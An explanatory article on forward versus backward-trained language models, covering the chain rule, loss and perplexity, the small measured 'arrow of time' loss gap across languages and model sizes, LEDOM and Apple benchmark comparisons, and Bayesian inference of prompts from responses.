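# The Arrow of Time in Language Models and the Uses of Backward-Trained Models

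## What is a backward language model, and why should direction make no difference?

A backward language model predicts a text from its end towards its beginning, estimating each word or piece of a word from the ones that come after it. Nearly all language models in use, including those behind chatbots, are forward models, which predict what comes next. Backward models are mainly research tools. Some researchers compare them with forward models to find out whether text is easier to predict in one direction. Others use them to infer an input from an output, such as the prompt that produced a reply or the question that an answer fits.

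In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people predict the letters of a text both forward and backward. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler recount in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) that he noted the two directions should, in theory, give equal results. The same theory applies to language models, yet in practice there is a small difference. Explaining why this is puzzling requires a unit of measurement and one rule of probability.

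### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, the units into which a program called a tokenizer splits text. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A tokenizer can encode "red", "Red" and " red" (with a space in front) differently. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can handle. Many studies of direction borrow the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

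Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

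To train the model, engineers run it over a huge amount of existing text and check the probability it gave, at every position, to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next token was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it was "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. Training adjusts the model's weights step by step to reduce the average loss over all positions. At each position the input is the true preceding text, not the model's own earlier predictions, so one bad prediction does not make the next one worse.

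The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a whole text is a product of many numbers below one. Such products soon become too small for a computer to store, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in another chapter, *N-gram Language Models* (2026). Logarithms turn the product into a sum. With the natural logarithm, ln, the unit of loss is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The total loss on a text is roughly the size, in nats, to which a compression program could shrink the text using the model's probabilities.

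Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which can be read as an average number of choices. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a language of three words, red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in that language. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", because the next word is usually easy to predict. The two losses are 1.10 and 0.64 nats per word. Both measures are averages per token and so depend on how the tokenizer splits the text, which is why Jurafsky and Martin recommend perplexity for comparing models that share a tokenizer.

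### Turning the text around

Papadopoulos and colleagues define a backward model as one trained in the same way as a forward model, but with the order of the tokens reversed. The two models have the same architecture, learning rate, batch size and training time, and they train on the same slices of text. The forward model gets each slice as (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), and the backward model gets it as (xₙ, …, x₂, x₁). The training code is unchanged and still trains the network to predict the next token in the sequence, which for the backward model is the token that came before in the original text. In an example from *Backwards Compatible* (Luo and Love, 2025), "The cat sat on the mat", a forward model learns to predict "sat" from "The cat", while a backward model learns to predict it from "on the mat". A backward model generates text starting with the last token, so its output has to be reversed before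 reading.

Backward models are trained on text that is reversed after tokenization. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recovering prompts, explains that reversing the letters or words of the raw text first can yield different tokens, whereas reversing the list of tokens keeps them all. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a backward model is trained separately on reversed sequences and develops its own internal representations, so it is more than a forward model run in reverse.

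Researchers use different names for backward language models. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, call theirs reverse language models. They trained two, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 435 billion tokens, each alongside a forward model with the same architecture, tokenizer and data. Suhail and colleagues call theirs an inverse model and its training previous-token prediction. Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, use "time reversed language model", including for forward models that work from answer to question.

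### The chain rule

A forward model does not estimate the probability of a whole text in one go. It estimates a series of conditional probabilities, and their product is the probability of the text. For three tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

A backward model multiplies a different series:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₃) · P(x₂ | x₃) · P(x₁ | x₂, x₃)

The left-hand side is the same number in both equations. Both are instances of the chain rule of probability, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(x₂ | x₁) is P(x₁, x₂) divided by P(x₁), and P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is P(x₁, x₂, x₃) divided by P(x₁, x₂). When P(x₁) is multiplied by these two fractions, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving only the probability of the whole text. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for texts of any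 length and for any fixed order of the tokens, including a shuffled one.

Taking negative logarithms turns both products into sums of losses:

forward losses added up = −ln P(x₁, …, xₙ) = backward losses added up

A forward model and a backward model assign the same probability to a text if each has learned the true conditional probabilities. The text has the same number of tokens in either direction, so the average loss and the perplexity are also equal.

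The forward and backward losses agree only in total and can differ at every token. Papadopoulos and colleagues show this with a small dataset, the 81 expressions of the form A × B = CD, where A and B run from 1 to 9 and CD is the product written with two digits (2 × 3 = 06). All 81 are equally likely, so a perfect model gives each a probability of 1/81 and has a total loss of ln 81, about 4.39 nats, on each.

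When a model predicts 3 × 4 = 12 forwards, the 3 is one of nine equally likely digits, so its loss is ln 9, or about 2.20 nats. The loss on the 4 is the same. These two digits determine the product, so the loss on the 1 and the 2 is zero.

In 3 × 4 = 12, a backward model predicts the 2 first. Twelve of the 81 expressions end in 2, so the loss on the 2 is ln(81/12), or 1.91 nats. Four of those twelve have a 1 before the 2 (2 × 6, 6 × 2, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3), so the loss on the 1 is ln 3, or 1.10. One of those four has 4 as its second factor, so the loss on the 4 is ln 4, or 1.39. The other factor can then only be 3, so the loss on it is zero. The signs × and = are always in the same place, so the loss on them is zero in either direction.

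| Token | Forward loss (nats) | Backward loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | 0 |
| 4 | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| 1 | 0 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| 2 | 0 | ln(81/12) ≈ 1.91 |
| Total | ln 81 ≈ 4.39 | ln 81 ≈ 4.39 |

The backward split changes from one expression to the next. In 7 × 7 = 49, the 9 contributes 3.01 nats because only four expressions end in 9. Only one of those four has a 4 before the 9, so the 4 contributes another 1.39 nats. Both sevens add nothing because 49 already determines them.

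The chain rule makes the total unpredictability of a text the same in both directions. A token at a given position can be less predictable from what follows it than from what precedes it, but this cannot be true on average over all the positions of a text. Yin and colleagues correctly state that the two directions share the same theoretical optimum, but they then explain their backward model's higher training loss by saying that tokens are, on average, less predictable from what follows them. Something other than the unpredictability of the text must account for the higher loss.

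### What a gap in loss measures

Real models learn the probabilities only approximately. Write P for the true distribution of texts and Q for the distribution that a model has learned. For any text, −ln Q equals −ln P plus ln(P/Q), and averaging over texts drawn from P gives

expected loss = H(P) + D_KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the data, the loss a perfect model would still have because text is not fully predictable. D_KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, the extra loss from the model's wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same.

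Suppose the three-colour language really produces red 80% of the time and each of the other two colours 10% of the time, independently of what came before. Its entropy is then 0.64 nats per word. The model that gives every colour a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10 nats per word. Better learning could remove the 0.46 nats of that loss that are divergence, but not the 0.64 nats that are entropy.

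A forward and a backward model of the same data face the same P and therefore the same entropy. Subtract one loss from the other and the entropy cancels:

backward loss − forward loss = D_KL(P ‖ Q_backward) − D_KL(P ‖ Q_forward)

The comparison does not require the exact entropy of English, which nobody knows. An arrow of time is a consistent gap in loss between two models that are identical except for direction. When such a gap appears, at least one of the models has learned the data imperfectly, and the model with the higher loss is further from the true distribution of the text. Text contains the same amount of information in both directions, but it may be harder to learn in one direction for this kind of network with this much training. There are several theories about why.

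We can infer less from equal losses than from a gap, because the two models may both be close to perfect or equally bad. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect near-equal losses when the dataset is very small or the model can use only a few tokens of context, since there is then little that the forward and backward models could learn differently.

This assumes that both models predict exactly the same thing, and Luo and colleagues find that much earlier work broke the assumption in small ways. One mistake is to leave out a special start token. The forward model then has nothing from which to predict the first token, so its total omits P(x₁), while the backward model's total omits P(xₙ), and the two totals measure different quantities. Another mistake is to train a new tokenizer on reversed text, which splits the text into different tokens. Papadopoulos's team tried this as an extra check and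 reported that it made little difference.

Luo and colleagues also object to experiments that compare p × q = m with m = p × q and treat the second as the reverse of the first. Reversed token by token, 3 × 4 = 12 becomes 21 = 4 × 3. This objection seems weaker, because their own theorem covers any fixed rearrangement of the tokens, including moving a product of fixed length to the front. The theory therefore predicts equal totals there too. But such an experiment is not a direct substitute for training a model on reversed text.

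### From output back to input

The practical uses of backward models split a text into a prompt x and a response y and look for the prompt given the response. The general name for this is backward inference, and all of it rests on Bayes' rule:

P(x | y) = P(y | x) · P(x) / P(y)

P(y | x) is the likelihood, the probability of the response given the prompt, which a forward model computes directly. P(x) is the prior, the probability of the prompt before the response is known. P(x | y) is the posterior, the probability of the prompt given the response. P(y) is the overall probability of the response across all possible prompts.

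The arithmetic dataset shows how the likelihood and the prior affect the posterior. Suppose the prompt is two factors and the response is their product. If the response is 12, four prompts could have produced it. Each has a prior of 1/81 and a likelihood of 1, because it makes 12 certain. The total probability of 12 is therefore 4/81, and each prompt has a posterior of 1/4. If the dataset contained 3 × 4 = 12 twice and every other expression once, the likelihoods would still be 1, but the posterior of 3 × 4 would rise to 2/5 because its prior would be twice that of each other prompt.

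When the prior is left out, searches on real models often produce unreadable prompts. Nando Tezoh and colleagues study programs that search for the prompt with the highest likelihood, and these tend to return pseudoprompts, which are strings of seemingly random tokens that make the desired answer very probable. The researchers attribute this to a badly posed search problem, because there are an enormous number of possible strings and nothing in P(y | x) favours the readable ones. Adding −ln P(x) to the quantity that the program minimises penalises strings that nobody would write.

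A term in Bayes' rule affects a ranking only if it differs between candidates. When the response y is fixed and the candidates are prompts, P(y) is the same for all of them and drops out. In backward scoring, the question x is fixed and the candidates are answers, so P(x) drops out and P(y) stays. Ranking answers by P(x | y) is then equivalent to ranking them by P(y | x) / P(y), which favors answers that are likely for this question but unlikely in general.

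Finding the prompt from the response can be much harder or much easier than the reverse, and this does not conflict with the chain rule. In the arithmetic dataset the product costs nothing once the factors are known, while the factors cost 0.88 nats on average once the product is known. The totals still balance, because predicting the product from scratch costs 3.51 nats and predicting the factors from scratch costs 4.39. Yin and colleagues state the general relation:

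H(Y | X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about the response when the prompt is known, and H(X | Y) is the reverse. In reasoning tasks, responses are usually longer and more varied than prompts, so the prompt is easier to predict from the response than the response is from the prompt. This difference comes from the data, and it would remain even if the forward and backward models were both perfect and had no arrow of time between them.

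In principle, a forward model already determines the posterior P(x | y), since it can compute both P(y | x) and P(x). But calculating the posterior also requires P(y), which is a sum over all possible prompts, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Researchers therefore train or prompt a model to estimate the posterior directly, and Yerram and colleagues compare three ways of doing so.

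One is the backward model proper. Join the prompt and the response, reverse the whole sequence, and it starts with the end of the response and finishes with the beginning of the prompt. Given a reversed response, the model continues into the prompt, last token first. If the prompt is already known, the probabilities of its tokens multiply to a score for it. Yerram and colleagues and Yin and colleagues trained such models from scratch. Nando Tezoh and colleagues took a cheaper path and fine-tuned a finished forward model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on question–answer pairs with the tokens reversed. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset.)

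Researchers can also train one network on both token orders, so that it can run in either direction. Yerram's team built such a model and tested it both ways.

The remaining way keeps the tokens in normal reading order. Developers can give a forward model the answer with an instruction such as "Generate a question that would result in the following answer", and the model generates the question. They can also fine-tune a forward model on examples that put the answer before the question. The chain rule permits this too, because P(x | y) can be factorised from the first token of the prompt as well as from the last.

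These methods estimate slightly different posteriors. A backward model trained on web text estimates which prompts precede a given response in web text. A prompted forward model estimates which question follows an answer and an instruction, and its training does not ensure that this estimate matches the result of applying Bayes' rule to its own forward probabilities. Neither estimate is specific to the target model, the model whose prompts someone wants to recover. Suhail and colleagues therefore train their backward model from scratch on text that the target model generated, then briefly on real prompts joined to the target's responses, so that it inverts the target's own likelihood.

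## Do language models predict text better forwards than backwards?

### Shannon's guessing experiment

Shannon first tested this question in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), using a person as the predictor. He wanted to estimate the entropy of English, and he reasoned that anyone who speaks the language already knows a great deal about its statistics. The subject is given the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next character, one of the 26 letters or a space, until correct. The experimenter records how many guesses each character takes. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject got 79 right on the first guess.

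In the reverse test, the subject knew the end of a passage and guessed the character before it. Shannon used two samples of 101 characters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. The table shows how many characters the subject got right on each guess.

| Guess | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Over 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 70 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Reverse | 66 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

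Shannon wrote that the reverse task was "subjectively much more difficult" but that the scores were only slightly poorer. The subject got 69% of the characters right on the first guess going forwards and 65% going backwards. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because there was only one subject and two samples of this size would typically differ by six or seven percentage points by chance. The subject apparently read a different sample in each direction, since each row adds up to 101. The subject had also spent a lifetime reading forwards, which could explain why guessing backwards felt harder.

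Shannon argued that text should, in theory, be equally predictable in both directions. The uncertainty about a letter, given the two letters before it, equals the entropy of three-letter blocks minus the entropy of two-letter blocks. For English he put these at 11.0 and 7.7 bits, which leaves 3.3 bits for the third letter. Reversing a text reverses every block but does not change how often it occurs, so both entropies and their difference stay the same.

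### GPT-2 in both directions

An untrained language model has not learned to predict text in either direction, so researchers can train one model forwards and another backwards and compare their losses. Papadopoulos and colleagues presented the founding experiment of this kind at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. It grew out of a theatre project, according to Papageorgiou's article *Large Language Models feel the direction of time*, from EPFL, the Swiss university where two of the three researchers worked.

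The team used CC-100, a collection of web text in many languages. For each language, they trained a tokenizer with the same vocabulary size as GPT-2's and cut the text into pieces of 255 tokens. Each piece overlapped the next by about half so that every token appeared at least once with a reasonable amount of context. They put a start token at the beginning of each piece for the forward model, and at the end for the backward model before reversing the whole sequence. They reversed the pieces only after sorting them into batches, so both models trained on the pieces in the same order.

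The main model was a version of GPT-2 Medium with 405 million parameters. The team trained it from random starting weights for one pass through the French dataset, about 27 billion tokens, and measured its loss on about 250,000 held-out pieces of text.

In English the final loss was 2.880 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards, a gap of 0.022 nats, or 0.76%. In French the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a gap of 0.074 nats, or 2.65%. The gap appeared after a short initial phase and stayed nearly constant for the rest of training.

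These gaps are small. Perplexity rises from 17.8 forwards to 18.2 backwards in English, and from 16.2 to 17.5 in French. The forward English model gives the correct token a probability of 5.6% on geometric average, and the backward model gives it 5.5%. A compression program that used the backward model's probabilities would produce English files about 0.76% larger than one that used the forward model's.

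The differences add up over a long text. In a 255-token piece of English, a gap of 0.022 nats per token comes to 5.6 nats, so the forward model gives a typical piece about 270 times the probability that the backward model does. For French, the factor is over 100 million. The difference is too small to notice in the prediction of a single word, but it is easy to measure over millions of tokens.

### Context length, model size and architecture

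Papadopoulos and colleagues varied how much text the model could use at once, training it with context lengths of 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The gap grew with the context length in both English and French. A model with a context of two tokens can only learn how often each pair of tokens occurs, which is equally easy in both directions. The growth suggests that the gap depends on relations between distant parts of a text.

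The models in this comparison did not all train on the same amount of text, because the team stopped each one when its losses had converged and the gap had stabilised. The batch sizes and step counts imply that the amount ranged from about 14 billion to 52 billion tokens. But the amount does not rise steadily with context length (the model with 256 tokens of context trained on less text than the one with 64), so it is unlikely to explain the pattern.

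Model size has a similar effect. The team trained models of six sizes, from 4.9 million to 405 million parameters, all with a context of 256 tokens. The gap was much smaller in the smallest models, and the smallest English model did slightly better backwards. A small model may be unable to use most of its context, and so behave like a model with a short one. The reversed result in English has no agreed explanation and may be noise.

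Across the sizes tested here, larger models improved more at forward prediction than at backward prediction, so the gap widened. It cannot keep growing with model size if larger models come ever closer to the true probabilities of the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues list how the gap depends on model size as an open question.

The team also tested two older kinds of network, the GRU and the LSTM. Unlike GPT-2, a transformer that can directly access any earlier token in its context, these recurrent networks process tokens one at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. The team trained recurrent networks with one, three and five layers on pieces of 256 tokens and again found a forward advantage, so the transformer architecture cannot be the whole explanation. They concluded that the arrow of time is a property of the data.

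### Other languages

The main language comparison covered eight languages from five families, including English, French, Greek, Turkish and Indonesian, and some of the models had 1.6 billion parameters. The forward model did better in all eight languages. After reviewers suggested further tests, the team added Tagalog, Arabic and Hebrew and got the same result. The table gives losses for six of the eleven languages, all from GPT-2 Medium.

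| Language | Forward loss (nats per token) | Gap (nats per token) | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.880 | 0.022 | 0.76 |
| Tagalog | 2.368 | 0.035 | 1.48 |
| Arabic | 3.446 | 0.066 | 1.91 |
| Hebrew | 3.288 | 0.078 | 2.37 |
| Greek | 2.802 | 0.069 | 2.46 |
| French | 2.788 | 0.074 | 2.65 |

The sizes of the gaps are only roughly comparable between languages, because each language has its own tokenizer and the amount of training differed. The Tagalog dataset was so small that the model went through it seven times, while the Arabic and Hebrew models made a single pass through theirs. These differences don't affect the direction of the gap, because the forward and backward models for each language share a tokenizer and a training schedule.

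A forward model reads Arabic and Hebrew in the order people say them, even though they are written from right to left, because computers store the characters in spoken order and the tokens follow that order. Tagalog was a test of word order, since its sentences usually begin with the verb, which is rare among languages. Papadopoulos and colleagues took the Tagalog result as a sign that the details of grammar and word order matter little. They could not explain why the French gap was more than three times as large as the English one.

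### Checks on the result

One possible source of error is the tokenizer. It builds its vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together, and a tokenizer trained on normal text might split words in a way that suits a forward model. To test this, the team reversed the French and Greek text character by character, trained new tokenizers on it, and trained models in both directions on the resulting tokens. If the tokenizer had caused the gap, the advantage should have switched to the models that read from the end of the text to the beginning. Instead, the models that followed the natural reading order still did better, and the losses changed very slightly (in French both directions got a little worse).

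The gap could also be due to random variation, since two models that start from different random weights can end up with different losses. Most of the results come from a single run in each direction. For Greek, the team ran the training four times and got a loss of 2.802 ± 0.005 forwards and 2.871 ± 0.003 backwards. The gap of 0.069 nats is about twelve times the combined error. The team did not repeat the English runs, but if English varies as much as Greek, its gap of 0.022 nats is still nearly four times the error. A chance gap in one language would also be unlikely to recur with the same sign in ten others.

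The team also trained the Greek models for a second pass through the data to see whether memorisation would change the result, and the gap stayed almost the same. Much of the test text probably also occurred in training, because the pieces of text overlap and the team appears to have shuffled them before setting some aside for testing. This could make the losses slightly too low, though a large model is unlikely to memorise much of a 27-billion-token dataset in one pass. It affects both directions equally, so it does not obviously favour the forward model.

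These checks are strong evidence that token order caused the gap, since nothing else differed between the two models, but they do not show that a backward model must always be worse. Using identical training settings is the fairest simple comparison, but researchers developed those settings by training forward models, so tuning them separately for each direction might narrow the gap. The experiments also used only web text, contexts of at most 512 tokens and models that are tiny by current standards.

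### A replication on scientific papers

In the closest replication, Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022. Each model went through the 1.3 billion tokens of text five times. The context length was 1,024 tokens, twice the longest that Papadopoulos's team used. They trained models of three sizes (124, 355 and 774 million parameters) on forward text, backward text and text with its tokens shuffled into a fixed order. They used three sets of starting weights for each combination of size and token order, for a total of 27 models.

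Luo and colleagues designed the experiment to avoid the mistakes they had criticised in earlier work. Papadopoulos's main language experiments had already avoided them by using a start token and one forward-trained tokenizer for both directions, so Luo's criticism does not undermine the original English and French results.

On 9,413 held-out texts, the forward and backward perplexities were very similar, with a correlation above 0.99. But the forward models had consistently lower perplexity, and the gap widened with model size. Luo and colleagues expressed the gap as Cohen's d, the average difference in perplexity divided by the standard deviation of the differences. They calculated the same measure for pairs of models that differed only in their starting weights, to show how much of the gap could be due to chance.

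| Parameters | Forward vs backward | Forward vs forward, different starting weights | Forward vs shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.38 |
| 355 million | 0.42 | 0.04 | 2.06 |
| 774 million | 0.67 | 0.14 | 2.15 |

At the smallest size, the starting weights affected the results more than the direction did, so those models alone would be poor evidence of an arrow of time. At the two larger sizes, direction mattered far more than the starting weights. If the differences between texts follow a bell curve, the forward model did better on about 58% of the texts at the smallest size and about 75% at the largest.

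Cohen's d measures how consistent a difference is, so these numbers cannot be converted directly into nats. They match the original experiment's two main findings, that forward models do better and that their advantage grows with model size. Reversal has a mild effect compared with shuffling, which separates neighbouring tokens and made the text much harder for the models to learn. Reversed text keeps those tokens next to each other.

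The evidence from larger models and less controlled experiments is more mixed. Yin and colleagues also found higher training loss in their backward models, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters, and these models learned more slowly. But *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained from scratch on German, Korean and Arabic reached similar losses in both directions. Loss curves that look similar could still differ by one or two per cent, which is all we would expect from the original experiments.

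Some studies reverse text in ways that make a direct comparison difficult. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) reversed each sentence separately and inserted a marker at a random place. Reversed Italian was easier for its models than normal Italian. But the sentences stayed in their normal order, so a model still predicted later sentences from earlier ones. The method therefore leaves out much of the long-range reversal that seems to matter most in Papadopoulos's experiments.

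*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much larger gap. A small GPT-2 model trained on BabyLM, a dataset meant to resemble the limited amount of language a child encounters, finished with a loss of 3.54 on reversed text and 2.81 on normal text. The difference of 0.73 nats is over thirty times the English gap in the original experiment. Direction alone is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap is so small in the matched experiments.

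### Grammar, code and DNA

The same comparison is possible for any sequential data. La Rosa (2025), in *Investigation on the Effect of Grammar on the Arrow of Time*, replaced every word in a text with its part of speech, so "The quick brown fox" becomes determiner, adjective, adjective, noun. This keeps much of the grammar, so if grammar caused the arrow of time, a gap between forward and backward prediction should remain.

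La Rosa trained models of four sizes, up to about 110 million parameters, on one to two gigabytes of text with a context of 64 tokens. In one version, each part of speech had a single token. In the other, each had a range of tokens and the program picked one at random every time, which made the vocabulary about as large as a normal model's. The largest English model had a loss of 2.0350 forwards and 2.0357 backwards in the single-token version, and 8.8820 forwards and 8.8850 backwards in the other. Both gaps are about 0.03%. No English gap exceeded 0.2%, and the largest, which favoured the backward model, disappeared when La Rosa changed the random seed or the dataset. Small models trained on Italian, Finnish and German had gaps of 0.02% or less.

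These results suggest that the order of the parts of speech is equally easy to learn in both directions. They are less decisive about the cause of the gap in normal text, because La Rosa used small models with short contexts, where Papadopoulos and colleagues found the weakest effect. As a check, he trained his smallest model on the actual English words, and a small forward advantage appeared. This makes the null result more convincing, but he gives no figure for the advantage and did not repeat the check with larger models. The advantage also differs from the original study's result, in which the smallest English model did slightly better backwards. La Rosa suspects that the earlier result was a statistical quirk or came from particular words.

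There is less evidence about data other than human language. *Arrows of Time for LLMs* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024), the slides for a conference talk, lists computer code, binary files, DNA and animal sounds as subjects for future research. In the slides for another talk, *The omnipresence of the Arrow of Time*, Papadopoulos says that code has an arrow of time, but he gives no losses or details of the experiment. He leaves the question open for DNA.

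## Do other studies find the same gap, and what do backward models do worse?

### Loss in larger models

The original experiments measured English and French losses in models with at most 405 million parameters. Two teams have since compared forward and backward prediction in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and both found higher loss for backward prediction.

Yin and colleagues named their two backward models LEDOM ("model" spelled backwards). The training text was mostly English and contained 435 billion tokens, with 284 billion from filtered web pages, 103 billion of mathematics and 48 billion of computer code. The context length was 8,192 tokens. Training one of the 7-billion-parameter models took 628 hours on 64 graphics processors, so repeating a run to check whether a result was due to chance would take a lot of computing. Yin and colleagues released the work in July 2025 and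 presented it a year later at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

Yin and colleagues plot the slower learning and higher final loss of their backward models but give no figures.

In an Apple experiment reported in *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained forward and backward models on 350 billion tokens from two collections of English web text, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Each model processed every text only once, so its training loss measures how well it predicted text it had not yet been trained on.

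| Parameters and training text | Forward loss | Backward loss | Gap (nats per token) | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, DCLM | 2.668 | 2.724 | 0.056 | 2.10 |
| 2 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 2.345 | 2.396 | 0.051 | 2.17 |
| 8 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 2.087 | 2.138 | 0.051 | 2.44 |

Zhang and colleagues describe these percentages as similar to the earlier ones. They are similar to the French gap, but the English gap here is more than twice the earlier one, which was 0.76%, or 0.022 nats. This is roughly what we would expect from the original experiments, where the gap grew with both model size and context length, since the Apple models are larger and have contexts of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens.

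Between 2 and 8 billion parameters, however, the gap in nats did not grow. The percentage rose only because the total loss fell. The 8-billion-parameter models also had a context four times as long, which should have widened the gap. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that the growth seen in small models may level off. About two-thirds of LEDOM's training text also came from DCLM, so its gap is probably similar.

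### LEDOM's benchmark results

Yin and colleagues tested their models on nine standard benchmarks. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Task | Forward 2B | Backward 2B | Forward 7B | Backward 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 40.22 | 19.82 | 57.28 | 39.06 |
| NQ-Open | Questions people typed into Google | 11.55 | 5.57 | 19.25 | 14.27 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 2.96 | 1.74 | 16.83 | 1.74 |
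| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 8.54 | 2.44 | 13.41 | 1.22 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 57.37 | 54.45 | 67.06 | 62.41 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 55.17 | 53.28 | 58.33 | 53.04 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 59.69 | 61.35 | 65.69 | 37.77 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 23.00 | 24.80 | 25.20 | 22.40 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 24.40 | 23.55 | 29.26 | 24.95 |

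At 7 billion parameters, the forward model leads on all nine benchmarks. At 2 billion, the backward model leads on BoolQ and OpenBookQA, but neither lead means much. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and all four models score about that or less. About 62% of BoolQ answers are yes, so always answering yes would beat the 2-billion-parameter backward model. The larger backward model scores 37.77% on BoolQ, almost exactly what it would get by always answering no, so the apparent collapse at the larger size may be a switch from always answering yes to always answering no. The backward models are also close to guessing on MMLU and WinoGrande.

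The other five benchmarks are more informative. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter backward model does about as well as the 2-billion-parameter forward model, and on HellaSwag its score is halfway between those of the two forward models. The larger backward model solved two of HumanEval's 164 problems, while its forward counterpart solved 22. On GSM8K, the two backward models score the same, while the forward score rises from 3% to 17% with the larger model.

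A 2% difference in loss seems too small to explain failures this large. The way Yin and colleagues gave the questions to the backward models probably caused some of them.

### Are the tests fair to a backward model?

A backward model cannot simply continue a question with its answer. To get answers from LEDOM, Yin and colleagues reversed the tokens of each question and had the model continue with the reversed reasoning steps and the reversed answer. In normal reading order, the answer therefore comes before the question, which is unusual in ordinary writing. For maths problems, they tried to make this order look natural with phrases such as "146 is the answer of the following question".

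The order of the reasoning steps is a bigger difficulty. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns 9 × $2 = $18. In reading order, LEDOM's solution has her selling 8 eggs at $2 each and concludes that she makes $16. But the model generates text from the end, so it produced the conclusion first and then the arithmetic leading up to it. A forward model can calculate the number of eggs and use it in the next step, whereas a backward model has to produce the total before it has calculated anything, so it loses most of the benefit of working step by step.

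A different prompt would only partly fix this. People usually write the working before the result, so a backward model trained on ordinary text learns to produce the result first. Similarly, a model writing a program from the last line to the first has to use variables before writing the lines that define them. Yin and colleagues also attribute the low HumanEval scores to programming being forward-oriented.

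The size of the losses fits this explanation. TriviaQA, NQ-Open, GSM8K and HumanEval require the model to generate an answer, and on all four the larger backward model scores at least 25% below its forward counterpart. On HellaSwag, where the model only has to compare the perplexity of given options, it scores 7% below. Facts may still be harder to retrieve backwards, but these tests cannot separate that from the effect of an unfamiliar format.

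Yin and colleagues acknowledge that forward-oriented tasks may not suit their backward model, and they give examples of tasks that run backward. When they gave it a worked answer about eating 3 eggs a day for 7 days, it wrote a question about a cat that loves eggs. Given a sentence saying that this was why Mike quit his job and started a business, it wrote a plausible account of his earlier life. But these are selected examples without scores, so we can't tell from them whether a forward model with a suitable prompt would do worse.

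Zhang and colleagues tested their backward models on multiple-choice benchmarks in the direction they were trained to predict. The backward models ranked each answer by how probable it made the question, P(question | answer), while the forward models ranked it by its probability given the question, divided by its length. The backward models won four of eleven benchmarks at both sizes. With 8 billion parameters, the backward model scored 31.7% against 25.0% on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. It lost the other seven, some by wide margins, such as 49.2% against 71.6% on HellaSwag.

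They also tried two rules that include the probability of the answer. One uses the total log-probability of the question and answer, and the other divides that total by their combined length. The table gives the results for the 2-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb-Edu.

| Benchmark | Forward | Backward, question given answer | Backward, both together | Backward, both together, divided by length |
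|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 42.40 | 44.40 | 24.60 | 37.00 |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.92 | 45.13 | 27.19 | 41.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 24.36 | 28.76 | 17.38 | 24.36 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 74.48 | 57.13 | 68.70 | 70.76 |
| ARC (school science) | 60.65 | 52.31 | 45.32 | 32.19 |
| HellaSwag | 60.57 | 44.34 | 43.38 | 33.73 |

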